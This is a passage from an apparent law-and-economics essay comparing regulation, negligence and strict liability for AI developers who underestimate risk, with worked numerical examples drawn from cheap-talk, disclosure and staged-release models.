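We have so far assumed that the regulator knows the average risk exactly, which is generous. Jolls and colleagues see no reason to think that holding office protects officials from overoptimism (in a passage headed "Behavioral Bureaucrats"). Officials who respond to public pressure may also adopt the public's mistakes. People tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily recall an example, so a well-publicised scare can lead officials to regulate a minor hazard strictly and ignore a larger one.

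There is some evidence that this happens. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied decisions about 130 hazardous waste sites under Superfund, the US government's cleanup programme. They found that the risk level that regulators aimed for depended largely on political variables and on biases in how people perceive risk. The study doesn't show how regulators would do with AI, but these regulators were professionals who made the same kind of decision repeatedly and still showed the familiar biases.

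The calculation can include such errors. Suppose the regulator estimates the average risk at m times its true size, so m = 2 means an estimate of twice the real risk. It then sets the standard too high or too low, and society loses 10 × (1/m − 1 + ln m) per party on top of the $1.50. The last column of the table shows how optimistic injurers would have to be for liability to do as badly.

| Regulator's error (m) | Loss from the standard, per party | Break-even k |
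|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $17.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | $4.60 | 0.44 |
| 1 | $1.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | $3.40 | 0.48 |
| 4 | $7.90 | 0.35 |
| 10 | $15.50 | 0.26 |

A regulator who overestimates the risk tenfold still does slightly better than injurers who estimate it at a quarter of its real size. But if injurers estimate it at half its real size, the regulator's estimate has to be within a factor of about two for regulation to do better than liability. When the regulator and the injurers underestimate the risk by the same factor, liability always does better by about $1.50, because the regulator makes the same error as the injurers and also treats them all alike.

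Overestimating a risk costs less in this example than underestimating it by the same factor, because excessive care wastes a few dollars while insufficient care multiplies the expected harm. The example probably makes strict regulators look better than they are, since the parties in it never respond to a harsh standard by giving up a useful activity. A rule that stops a company from releasing a valuable and fairly safe AI model could cost far more than the precautions.

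### Capture and feedback

Regulatory capture, in which the interests affected by regulation gain influence over the regulator, could push m in either direction. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls AI a prime example of an industry prone to capture, because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and they know more than their regulators. Officials who recognise that they lack knowledge look for experts, many of whom work for the companies. If the regulator adopts the companies' estimate, m equals k. With both at 0.25, the standard costs $17.60 per party and liability costs $16.14, so the public would be slightly better off without the standard.

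This can happen without corruption, as Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out in arguing against a central AI regulator. It also notes that AI threatens the economic interests of many other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Those groups would gain from a regulator who exaggerated the risks.

Porrini's *Modelling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares regulation subject to capture with a form of environmental liability that extends to a polluter's financiers. Even with capture, either can be the better choice, depending on how strong the capture is, how much damage an accident would do and how well care works, among other things.

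A more general argument for distrusting regulators is that they learn less from their mistakes than companies do. Cooper and Kovacic (2012), in *Behavioral economics*, describe a regulator that chooses a compromise between the policy it thinks best in the long run and the one its political overseers will reward. Bias can shift its view of the best policy towards what is popular in the short run. Ambition has the same effect, so an outsider who sees only the policy can't tell which of the two influenced it. Companies get quick feedback from prices and profits, and may go out of business if they keep making mistakes. Regulators may wait years to find out whether a policy worked, or never find out because nobody checks, and their agencies usually survive. Cooper and Kovacic therefore expect markets to correct companies' biases more effectively than agencies correct their own. To make up for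 the missing feedback, they suggest that agencies assign staff to argue against each proposed intervention and reward officials for results instead of activity.

Their argument works well for decisions such as pricing, where a company can see its mistakes in the next set of accounts, but it is much weaker for rare catastrophes. A company that spends too little on preventing a disaster saves money every year until the disaster happens, so the mistake looks like good management until then.

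## How liability rules treat an injurer who underestimates risk

Courts award damages after an accident, but a company has to choose its precautions beforehand, when it can only estimate the risk. Under strict liability, its choice depends on its own estimate. Under negligence, a company that meets the court's standard of care owes no damages, so it may meet that standard even if it thinks the court greatly overestimates the risk. Negligence might therefore work better when injurers underestimate risk, as long as the court knows what the right precautions are.

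### Whose estimate sets the level of care

In Shavell's example, a party that could do $55,000 of harm should spend $86.12 on care, which leaves $10 of expected harm. If the party sees only half the risk (an optimism factor, k, of 0.5), it spends $79.19 under strict liability.

Under a negligence rule that requires spending $86.12 on care, the party still thinks $79.19 is the sensible amount. But if it spends only $79.19, it will be liable, and it expects to pay another $10 in damages, for a total of $89.19. Meeting the standard costs less, so it spends the $86.12.

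A party with a k of 0.25 would rather fall short of the negligence standard. It would spend $72.26 on care, expect to pay $10 in damages and think it had saved almost $4, but its expected damages are really $40. Negligence produces ideal care when k is above about 0.37, and the same low level of care as strict liability when k is below that. This threshold shifts somewhat if spending reduces risk differently. For example, it is about 0.30 if the probability of an accident falls with the square of spending.

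This assumes that the party knows the standard in advance. In *Más allá de la Responsabilidad*, a translation of their *Beyond Liability* (2009), Parisi and Luppi point out that optimists judge what the law requires by their own perception of the risk. They think that they have already taken reasonable care and that more would cost money without reducing their liability. A party with a k of 0.5 that expects the court to share its estimate of the risk will spend $79.19 under either rule, and under negligence it will be surprised when the court finds it liable.

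### When injurers and victims disagree

Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, works out which rule is best when injurers and victims hold different beliefs about the same risk. Under strict liability, the injurer chooses its care, x, to minimise:

c(x) + p_I(x) × d

Here c(x) is the cost of care, p_I(x) is the probability of harm as the injurer sees it, and d is the damages the injurer would pay. The victim's own estimate of the probability, p_V(x), doesn't appear, so it doesn't affect how much care the injurer takes. The victim expects to lose p_V(x) × (h − d), where h is the harm and h − d is the part that damages don't cover.

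In most economic models, damages should equal the harm. Franzoni finds that they should be higher if the injurer is more optimistic than the victim. Suppose the injurer puts the chance of an accident at 1 percent and the victim puts it at 4 percent. By their own estimates, another $100 of damages would cost the injurer $1 and be worth $4 to the victim. If the victim paid the injurer $2 in advance for the promise of an extra $100 after an accident, both would think they had gained. But higher damages also make the injurer spend more on preventing accidents, and a victim who would collect more than the harm doesn't want to pay for that. This limits the gain from raising damages.

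Under negligence, Franzoni would base the standard of care on the victims' beliefs about the risk, because they bear the risk that remains when the injurer complies. But if the injurer is more optimistic than the victims, strict liability with damages greater than the harm is better than negligence. Franzoni suggests this rule for new products in AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, where consumers might reasonably be sceptical, and expects it to benefit consumers and industry.

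The argument depends on the injurer and the victim holding different but reasonable beliefs, meaning that each belief is compatible with the available evidence. The comparison with negligence relies heavily on this assumption. Franzoni recognises that a strong optimist might prefer to breach the standard and pay damages, but sets the case aside because a lawmaker should then prefer strict liability too. That makes sense if the injurer may be right about the risk, but if it has misread the evidence, its willingness to bear the risk is also a result of that mistake.

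A developer's optimism can be a reason for strict liability or for a standard of care, depending on whether the evidence supports it. The evidence about catastrophic risks from AI is thin enough to allow a wide range of reasonable estimates. Evidence about other risks is sometimes stronger, as when NASA's lowest estimates of the risk of a booster failure were hard to reconcile with the record of earlier rockets.

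Another difficulty is that Franzoni judges a rule by whether the injurer and victim would choose it together. A company can make such a bargain with its customers through the price, but people whose computers are damaged by an escaped worm never had the chance to negotiate and may not have heard of the company.

### Multiplying damages to correct a mistake

Higher damages can also correct a plain error. An injurer with a k of 0.25 chooses its care as though only a quarter of the damages were at stake. If courts award four times the harm, the higher award offsets the underestimate, and the injurer spends the ideal $86.12 on care. It also judges the cost of its activity correctly, so it doesn't do too much of it.

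In Shavell's example, Franzoni's condition also gives damages of four times the harm if the victims see the true risk, but this match is a coincidence. If the probability of an accident instead falls with the square of spending, Franzoni's condition still gives damages of four times the harm for an injurer who sees half the true risk, although twice the harm is enough to restore ideal care.

The correction works only if the court knows k, and rare disasters leave no record from which to measure it. A court that knew the true risk well enough to work out k could set a standard of care instead. An injurer may also eventually notice that it has been too optimistic. With a k of 0.25, it expects to pay $10 in damages for each activity but pays $40 on average under the multiplier. If it then sees the risk accurately but still faces fourfold damages, it will spend $13.86 too much on care, for a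 net loss to society of $6.36.

A single multiplier is also a compromise when companies differ in how much of the risk they see. If half of them see the whole risk and half see a quarter of it, the best multiplier is 2.5. The average loss from optimism then falls from about $8 to $2.23, which is still more than the $1.50 lost under Shavell's uniform safety standard.

Finally, a company can't pay more than it has. If the party that could do $55,000 of harm has $80,000 in assets, it can't pay a fourfold award of $220,000, and raising the award above $80,000 has no effect on its care. With a k of 0.25, it acts as though damages were $20,000. A company that could cause a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the harm even once, in which case a multiplier has no effect on its care.

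The liability rule may itself affect k. Friehe and Pham (2024), in *Product liability and firm owners' delegation to overconfident managers*, model strictly liable firms whose owners choose how overconfident their managers are. The owners always choose managers who overrate how well the firm's safety measures work, but the degree of overconfidence depends partly on how the law allocates liability. If a court measured k and then raised damages, the increase might therefore change k.

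A damages multiplier is safer under negligence. If courts double the damages for companies that fall short of the standard, the party with a k of 0.25 expects falling short to cost $89.19 instead of $82.26, so it now meets the standard. A company that sees the risk accurately would have met the standard anyway and pays no damages, so the multiplier doesn't make it waste money. Courts therefore don't need to know exactly how optimistic each company is, but they do need to make the standard clear, because careful companies that are unsure of it will overspend to avoid liability. Doubling damages also faces a legal obstacle, because American courts generally reserve punitive damages for conduct such as malice or recklessness, and a company that sincerely thought its product was safe may have shown neither.

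### When a small risk counts as zero

An optimism factor shrinks every risk by the same proportion, but people may also ignore small risks entirely. In *Probability Errors*, Eric Posner (2003) studied injurers who treat any probability below a certain threshold as zero. Such an injurer may take too little care, the right amount or too much, depending on the threshold.

Shavell's numbers can show why. With ideal care, the party that could do $55,000 of harm has a 1 in 5,500 chance of an accident, and care and expected harm together cost $96.12. The table shows what this party does under strict liability if it treats any risk at or below a given floor as zero but judges larger risks accurately.

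| Floor | Spending on care | Total cost as the injurer sees it | Actual total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $86.12 | $96.12 | $96.12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $92.10 | $92.10 | $97.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $69.08 | $69.08 | $124.08 |

With a floor of 1 in 20,000, the party would have to spend about $99 to make the risk seem to be zero, which isn't worth it, so it takes ideal care. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, it takes too much care, because spending about $6 more than the ideal amount seems to eliminate all its expected damages. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, the party takes too little care, because the risk seems to be zero long before it has spent enough. In this example, the party takes too much care when the floor is between about 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 5,500, and too little when the floor is higher.

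Moderate optimism can therefore make an injurer more careful than it should be, which never happens when the injurer sees every risk as the same fraction of its true size. But whenever the floor changes the level of care, the injurer also does too much of the risky activity. The party with a floor of 1 in 10,000 thinks its activity costs $92.10 each time, so it will go ahead for a benefit of $95, even though the real cost is $97.60.

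Negligence eliminates the excessive care, because an injurer who has spent $86.12 owes nothing and has no reason to spend more. It doesn't help with an injurer whose floor is 1 in 1,000. That injurer would spend $69.08, expect no accident and ignore the standard.

An AI developer could make this kind of mistake by adding one safeguard and then assuming the risk is gone. In the example of the worm that would do $100 million of damage, spending $2 million on containment leaves a 4 percent chance of escape, and spending $5 million leaves 3 percent. A company that treats 3 percent as zero will buy the $5 million containment. The $2 million containment would have been better, because the extra $3 million reduces the expected damage by only $1 million.

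If the company treats a 4 percent risk as zero, it buys the right containment but believes that each test costs $2 million, when the cost including expected damage is $6 million. It will therefore run a test that is worth $3 million. Because it sees no risk left to reduce, it will also turn down a second safeguard that costs $100,000 and would save $1 million in expected damage by cutting the risk from 4 percent to 3 percent.

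Few people would openly call a 4 percent risk zero, but a company may treat a much smaller risk as zero, and that risk can matter just as much if the company takes it often. If one conversation in 100 million leads to serious harm, the company should expect about ten serious harms in a billion conversations.

### Forgiving optimism

Luppi and Parisi (2016), in *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors*, conclude that the best way to correct optimism about risk may often be to forgive it and shield optimists from liability. They also compare two rules for careless victims: comparative negligence, which reduces the victim's damages, and contributory negligence, which denies them entirely. The two rules work equally well in standard models, but Luppi and Parisi find that optimism gives comparative negligence an advantage.

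The earlier article by Parisi and Luppi illustrates the case for forgiveness with a driver and a pedestrian who both underestimate the risk of an accident. Each notices the other's optimism but not their own. If courts require the care an unbiased driver would take, the pedestrian can predict that the driver will fall short and have to pay, and so has no reason to be careful. If courts instead require only the care a driver with average optimism would take, the driver will probably owe nothing, so the pedestrian has to watch out.

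In their numerical example, ideal care is 0.045 for each person. When courts punish the driver's optimism under a simple negligence rule, the driver takes care of 0.0625 and the pedestrian takes none. When courts forgive it, the driver's care falls to 0.039 and the pedestrian's rises to 0.048. The pedestrian's level of walking also falls from 1 to 0.32, close to the ideal of 0.35. The driver drives too much either way. Forgiving the optimism has no effect under strict liability, because the driver pays however careful they were.

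Comparative negligence avoids some of the problem because each party can expect to bear part of the loss if they are careless, so neither can simply rely on the other's fault.

The case for forgiveness depends on the victim being able to foresee the danger and do something about it. A pedestrian can wait for the car to stop, but someone who might catch an engineered virus made with the help of an AI model can do very little and probably doesn't know which models are dangerous. If courts forgave a developer with a k of 0.25 in Shavell's example, they would lower the standard of care from $86.12 to $72.26. Society would lose $16.14 per party, and the strangers at risk would take no extra care to compensate.

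Cyberattacks are a less clear case, because a hospital can install security updates and keep backups. But to judge how much protection it needs, the hospital would have to know what new models can do, and the developer knows more about that. The argument works best for business customers. A company that lets an AI agent make payments from its bank account can limit the amounts or require an employee's approval. Comparative negligence would give it a reason to do so while leaving the developer partly liable.

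The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would similarly excuse a developer that sincerely underestimated the risk, but most victims could do little to prevent the catastrophic harms the bill covers.

Parisi and Luppi want courts to excuse only the average optimism of people in similar circumstances. If courts excused whatever an individual injurer believed, people could pretend to be more optimistic than they are. The average for drivers covers millions of people, but the average for developers of the most advanced AI models would cover only a few companies, all with money at stake. If those companies became more optimistic together, the law would require less care from them.

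### Overconfident buyers and accurate firms

Strict liability works much better when buyers, rather than injurers, underestimate the risk. In *Controlling Product Risks when Consumers are Heterogeneously Overconfident*, Baniak and Grajzl (2014) assume that firms know how dangerous their products are, while each consumer sees only some fraction of the risk. Without liability, competing firms sell overconfident consumers the cheap, dangerous products they want. If firms have to pay for all the harm, they include the cost of accidents in their prices and take ideal care, whatever their customers believe.

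Partial damages do nearly as well. If buyers see a quarter of the risk and firms expect to pay 80 percent of the harm, Baniak and Grajzl's formula implies that the firms take as much care as if they and their customers saw 85 percent of the risk. With Shavell's numbers, this costs society only 14 cents per party, compared with $16.14 if there were no liability. But if the victims are strangers and the injurer sees a quarter of the risk, an injurer who expects to pay 80 percent of the harm acts on only 20 percent of the expected harm, and the loss is almost $24.

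When damages fall short of the harm, Baniak and Grajzl find that adding a minimum quality standard can help. The most overconfident consumers may still buy products whose dangers outweigh their benefits, and the standard takes those products off the market. The standard can be more lenient alongside liability than it would need to be on its own.

When buyers underestimate a product's risks, strict liability corrects their mistake by making the firm decide how safe the product should be. This can make matters worse if the firm is the one underestimating the risks. Buyers who saw the risks accurately would have paid more for a safer product, but they have less reason to do so once they expect compensation for any harm. A business that buys an AI agent may well underestimate its risks, but this supports strict liability only if the developer estimates them more accurately.

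### Where courts learn what care is possible

Negligence has a similar weakness, because judges and juries don't know on their own how to make an AI model safe. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that there is no single authoritative federal standard of care for AI, and expects courts to build one from sources such as industry practices, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. AI companies produce or influence much of this material. If they underestimate a risk, their practices and policies will probably reflect that error, and the court may judge them by their own estimate of the risk.

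American courts can hold a company liable even if it followed its industry's customs. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though most tugboat companies didn't supply radios. The court knew what radios could do, since anyone could buy one. But it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a different way of training a model would have prevented an accident, especially if nobody has tried it.

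According to Lawfare, courts also draw on precedent and scientific opinion, and often treat the violation of a relevant safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They can also examine the accident and ask what would have prevented it, though defendants will object that this relies on hindsight. The malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan favours would make courts less dependent on the industry, because a plaintiff could get to a jury without identifying the missing precaution.

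The problem is more serious when all developers make the same mistake. If only some do, a plaintiff can point to a safeguard that a more careful rival uses, or to one that the defendant's own engineers proposed and its managers rejected. If every developer thinks a danger is negligible, there may be no such safeguard, and a court will struggle to find that a reasonable company would have had one. The developer then pays nothing, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm and might reconsider its estimate.

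## What an authority can learn from an interested developer

A regulator that doesn't trust its own estimate of a model's risk can ask the developer. But the developer knows that its answer will affect the decision, and it usually wants a more permissive decision than the regulator would make with the same facts. How much the regulator can learn depends on how much their interests differ and on whether the developer can back up what it says.

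### Advice from someone with a stake in the decision

In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an expert knows a fact and sends a message to somebody whose decision will affect them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the expert can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel found that the expert reveals, in effect, only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

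Suppose a regulator decides what share of potential customers, from 0 to 1, may use a new AI model. The best share for the public, t, depends on how dangerous the model is. The developer knows t, but the regulator knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator wants to allow t and the developer wants t + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the share allowed and the share it wants, so large misses are much worse than small ones.

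Let b be 0.05, and suppose that 40 percent of customers should get the model. If the regulator believes any figure it hears, the developer will say 45 percent. A regulator who expects this will subtract five points, so the developer will say 50 percent, and so on. The regulator can't rely on exact figures, but it can rely on broad categories:

| Best share for the public | Developer's report | Share the regulator allows |
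|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | "Narrow release" | 7% |
| 13% to 47% | "Medium release" | 30% |
| Above 47% | "Wide release" | 73% |

The developer that wants 45 percent gets 30 percent if it reports "medium" and 73 percent if it reports "wide". Since 30 is closer to 45, it truthfully reports "medium".

At each boundary, the developer has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, shows that each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which has to equal 1. Since L must be positive, N reports are possible only if:

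2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b at 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three reports and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. If b is 0.25 or more, even two reports are too many, and the regulator learns nothing. The regulator may also learn nothing at a lower b, because a developer whose reports are all ignored has no reason to make them informative.

A regulator learns more from a developer's bad news than from its reassurance, because the ranges get wider in the direction the developer prefers. The regulator can place the best share within a range of 13 points if the developer says "narrow release", but only within 53 points if it says "wide release".

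A regulator often decides only whether to approve a release. If a developer wants approval no matter how dangerous its model is, it will always call the model safe, and the regulator learns nothing from the claim. But most developers would lose something from an accident, so their claims can be informative. Suppose the risk of serious harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 percent, and the regulator will approve a model only if it expects the risk to be below 10 percent. A developer that wants to release at any risk below 18 percent will call all those models safe. Their average risk is 9 percent, so the regulator should approve them, even though some have a risk above 10 percent. If the developer's cutoff is 30 percent, the average is 15 percent and the regulator should ignore what it says.

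Liability can therefore make developers' reports more useful, because a developer that has to pay for harm has a lower cutoff. But the cutoff applies to the risk the developer sees. If the developer sees only half the true risk (an optimism factor, k, of 0.5), a cutoff of 18 percent corresponds to a true risk of 36 percent, and its assurances are worthless again.

### When deference works

In the example with three reports, the regulator's typical error (the root of the average squared error) is about 13 percentage points. If it ignored the developer and always allowed 50 percent, its typical error would be 29 points. If it let the developer decide, the result would be only about 5 points too permissive. A developer that makes the decision itself has no reason to hide information, and here the benefit of using that information outweighs the regulator's loss of control. Letting the developer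 decide works better than always allowing 50 percent as long as b is less than about 0.33.

Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, reach a related result for decisions with many options and many unknowns. They find an equilibrium in which the expert only gives advice, yet the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority. Unlike in Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, this outcome is efficient, meaning no other choice would be better for both sides.

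This is probably the best argument for deference, and it assumes the expert is right about the facts. If the developer also overestimates the safe share by 35 points, letting the developer decide produces a typical error of 34 points, which is worse than guessing.

### Learning from a sincere optimist

A developer may also overstate the safe share through an honest mistake. Suppose it thinks 45 percent of customers should get the model, when the right figure is 40, and reports 45. If the regulator knows that the developer is always five points too optimistic, it can subtract five to get the right figure. A strategic developer with the same five-point bias would tell the regulator only which of three ranges the figure was in.

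The sincere developer has to keep reporting its real belief even after it learns about the correction. The developer believes that the regulator is turning a correct figure into a wrong one, and that it could prevent this by reporting 50 percent. If it did so, it would be a strategist, even though it would still think it was helping the regulator get the right answer.

The advantage of sincerity also disappears if the regulator doesn't know how optimistic the developer is. Suppose a sincere developer is equally likely to be unbiased or 30 points too optimistic. A report of 60 percent could then mean 60 or 30. The regulator's typical error is about 13 points, the same as with the strategist whose five-point bias it knew. If the possible optimism is 50 points, the error is about 19.

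An honest disagreement gives both sides a reason to look for evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other person, on average, closer to the view they themselves started with. A developer that sincerely thinks its model is safe should therefore expect informative tests to bring the regulator closer to its view.

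### When silence is bad news

Test results differ from cheap talk because outsiders can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces a separate line of theory, in which people can withhold information but can't lie, to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom.

Imagine four developers whose test results show risks of 1, 4, 10 and 25 percent. The regulator knows that each has results but not what they are. If all four stay silent, it assumes the average, 10 percent. The developers at 1 and 4 percent would look better by publishing, so they publish. The average for the two silent ones is now 17.5 percent, so the developer at 10 percent publishes too. The regulator then knows that the last one is at 25 percent, although that developer has disclosed nothing.

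So in theory, a regulator could learn everything without compelling anyone to speak, but only if good developers can prove that they are good. In Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), a set of lecture slides, full disclosure follows if each sender can prove that its case is at least as good as it really is. If senders can prove only that their case is no better than it really is, they typically don't want to, and no new informative outcome appears. A lot of evidence about AI models is of this second kind. For example, a successful attack proves that somebody can break a model's safeguards, but even a thousand failed attacks don't rule that out.

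The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument also fails if outsiders can't tell whether the evidence exists. Suppose there are 80 developers, 20 at each of the four risk levels, and only half of each group have run the tests. The 40 without results have to stay silent, and their average risk is 10 percent. If the ten that have tested and found a risk of 25 percent stay silent too, the average for all 50 silent developers is 13 percent. The tested developers at 10 percent therefore still prefer to publish, but those at 25 percent don't. A regulator with a limit of 15 percent would approve every silent developer, including the ten that knew their risk was 25 percent.

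AI developers are well placed to hide bad results, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run, how many times it ran them or which results it left out. A developer that might have to hide bad results may also decide not to run the test. Ramakrishnan saw the same incentive to stay ignorant in liability. If the law required every developer to run a particular test, outsiders would again have reason to suspect a developer that didn't report its result.

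### Charging for harm when beliefs differ

Sometimes nobody has the evidence yet. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model a developer and a regulator who are both uncertain how much harm an AI system will do to other people. The developer is never more pessimistic than society, and nobody else can observe its beliefs. It can release the system to everyone, or first to a limited group of users. The limited release may show how harmful the system is before the developer decides whether to expand or withdraw it.

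The standard economic remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes the harm for the damage it does. If the charge depends on the harm that actually happens, it works like strict liability. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a charge gives the ideal result if the developer and society agree about the risk, but not if they disagree.

For example, suppose each user gets a value of 1 from the system, all of which the developer can collect in the price. Each user also exposes 100 people to possible harm. Society expects this to cost each of them 0.02, while the developer expects 0.005, so k is 0.25. The two sides calculate the gain from each user as follows:

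Society: 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1

Fully liable developer: 1 − 100 × 0.005 = 0.5

The developer releases the system even though it knows it will pay for all the harm. It would withhold it only if it foresaw more than half of the harm that society expects.

The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, which is 2 per user. The developer would then lose 1 on every user, so it would hold the system back whatever it believed. This settles whether to release the system, but not how many people to test it on first.

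Suppose the cost to each person is either 0 or 0.04, and a test could show which. Society thinks the two are equally likely, while the developer puts the chance of 0.04 at one in eight. These odds give the averages of 0.02 and 0.005. If the system turns out to be harmless, each later user will be worth 1; otherwise the developer will have to withdraw it. Society therefore values the test at 0.5 per later user, and the developer values it at 0.875 because it is more confident that the system is harmless. An optimistic developer will test on too many people even if it faces the right charge for harm. If the chance of learning the answer grows with the square root of the number of test users, the developer will want about three times as many test users as society does.

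A regulator could raise the charge on the test to correct for this, but it would have to know how optimistic the developer was. If it asked, the developer could lower its bill by exaggerating its worry, whereas developers seeking approval have a reason to sound confident. With a flat charge based on the average developer, the regulator wouldn't need to know each developer's optimism, but the charge would generally still fall short of the ideal.

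### Testing first, then deciding

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of users directly. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it sets a maximum number of test users, looks at the results with the developer, and then either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator allows, so they all test on exactly that number, and the regulator doesn't need to find out what they believe.

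The rule also works when a company couldn't pay for the harm. A complicated enough tax could achieve the same result by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users, but that would amount to a limit on users.

Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos to learn about risks to society. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a developer would do this.

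That example also raises doubts about the assumption that developers are the optimists. Guerreiro and colleagues call the assumption "natural" in the 2025 version of their paper, and in the 2026 version they say it is consistent with concerns that developers may underestimate harm, but it isn't a finding in either version. The famous disagreements they cite aren't simply between industry and everyone else. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed fears about AI, but so did Richard Sutton, a university professor. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared their expertise, left Google to warn about the dangers.

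A limit on users doesn't affect a liable developer that is more worried than the regulator. The developer may test on fewer people than the regulator wants, or on nobody. This is safer than testing on too many, but the public might lose a useful product, and the regulator would need some way to encourage testing as well as restrain it.

### Whose beliefs define the best outcome

A more serious difficulty is that Guerreiro and colleagues use the regulator's beliefs to decide which outcome is best, whereas Franzoni gave weight to the beliefs of both injurers and victims. In the example above, each user makes society worse off by 1 if the regulator is right, but better off by 0.5 if the developer is right, and blocking the release would lose that benefit. Somebody who could only allow or forbid the release, and who didn't know which side to believe, should forbid it if they gave the regulator's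 figure more than a one in three chance of being right.

A test reduces the importance of this choice because it produces evidence that both sides can see. But a small test is unlikely to reveal a rare harm. If a system causes a disaster for one user in a million, a test on 10,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of showing it. A test also doesn't help if the release is irreversible, as when a company publishes an AI model for anyone to download. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator then allows or forbids the release based on its initial estimate, so the quality of the decision depends on how good that estimate is.

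The model also leaves out what developers know that regulators don't. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the difference in beliefs as honest disagreement under uncertainty, and say that extracting hidden information isn't their central problem. They accept that charging developers for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagree with them only a little and can't escape paying. They see America's reliance on liability as consistent with presuming that developers know more about the risks.

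A developer and a regulator can disagree widely because the developer knows more. A developer that puts the risk at a quarter of the regulator's figure may have seen reassuring test results, or it may be too optimistic. The regulator can't tell which from the size of the gap and would have to see the results.

### Why more companies can mean less information

A regulator that doubts one company's advice might ask its rivals, who also understand the technology. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, explain why this may not help. In their model, a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology. An incumbent company profits from the existing market, and several others hope to enter with the new technology. The company with the best product takes the whole market. All the companies know how good every product would be, but the regulator doesn't, and it worries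 more than they do about a harmful one.

The regulator can trust an incumbent that has no rivals, because it recommends the new technology only when its new product would be better than its existing one, which is also what the regulator wants. Once there are rivals, the incumbent recommends the technology only if it would also win the new market, so it stays quiet about improvements that would put it out of business. An entrant earns nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so it recommends approval whenever it would win, even with a harmful product, and the regulator can't learn anything about quality from its support.

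The effect can be large. Suppose each company's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator blocks the technology unless it gets a credible recommendation. The following figures follow from Callander and Li's assumptions:

| Companies | Chance that the best new product is an improvement | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
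| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With ten companies, the new technology is almost certain to be an improvement, but the incumbent wins only a tenth of the time. The one company the regulator can trust therefore has less reason to speak, even though nobody's beliefs about the technology have changed.

If there are enough companies, the regulator may expect the best product to be good enough to approve unless somebody gives it a reason not to. It then makes the opposite mistake of approving a harmful technology. The incumbent may warn of the harm, but it would say the same about a good technology that threatened its profits, so the regulator ignores the warning whenever an entrant supports approval. The more companies there are, the less likely the regulator is to find out in time that a product is harmful.

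Callander and Li illustrate the incumbent's side with FM radio. In the 1930s the American broadcaster RCA told regulators that FM would interfere with AM radio and early television. The regulators restricted FM heavily, and the public waited more than a decade for a better technology. For AI, Callander and Li suggest Google as an incumbent in internet search, with chatbot makers among the entrants. A regulator could find an established company's safety warning hard to believe even if it were accurate.

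One remedy they consider is to give the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology. The incumbent may then recommend a technology that will eventually ruin it, because it can profit in the meantime. But the public has to wait longer for better products from the incumbent's rivals, and the regulator doesn't know how long the monopoly would need to last.

The result depends on how companies behave when they have nothing to gain. If three or more companies all know the truth, there is another equilibrium in which they all report it and the regulator ignores any single company that disagrees with the rest. Callander and Li set this aside because it requires companies to lobby for a decision that won't benefit them. They may be right about lobbying, but a regulator with the power to demand answers wouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering them.

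Their model also excludes hard evidence and small-scale trials. It is meant for technologies that are difficult to reverse once released, and their example is AI that surpasses humans. If a company can withdraw a system, a regulator could run the kind of limited test that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, and the results wouldn't depend on which company stood to win the market.

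## Why people inside a firm may underestimate its risks

The companies in Callander and Li's model all know the truth and only choose what to say about it. Staff at a real company have to work out the risk from incomplete evidence, and they may sincerely underestimate it. They may be overconfident, as people tend to be. They may engage in motivated reasoning, giving more weight to evidence for the answer that suits them. Or everybody may judge the evidence they see fairly, but bad news may not get from the people who find it to the people who make the decisions. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

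### Overconfidence

People can become overconfident, or surer than the evidence warrants, when they settle on an answer and then look harder for supporting reasons than for opposing ones. An engineer who designed a safeguard, for example, can easily explain how it will stop an attack but may never try to imagine an attack that gets past it.

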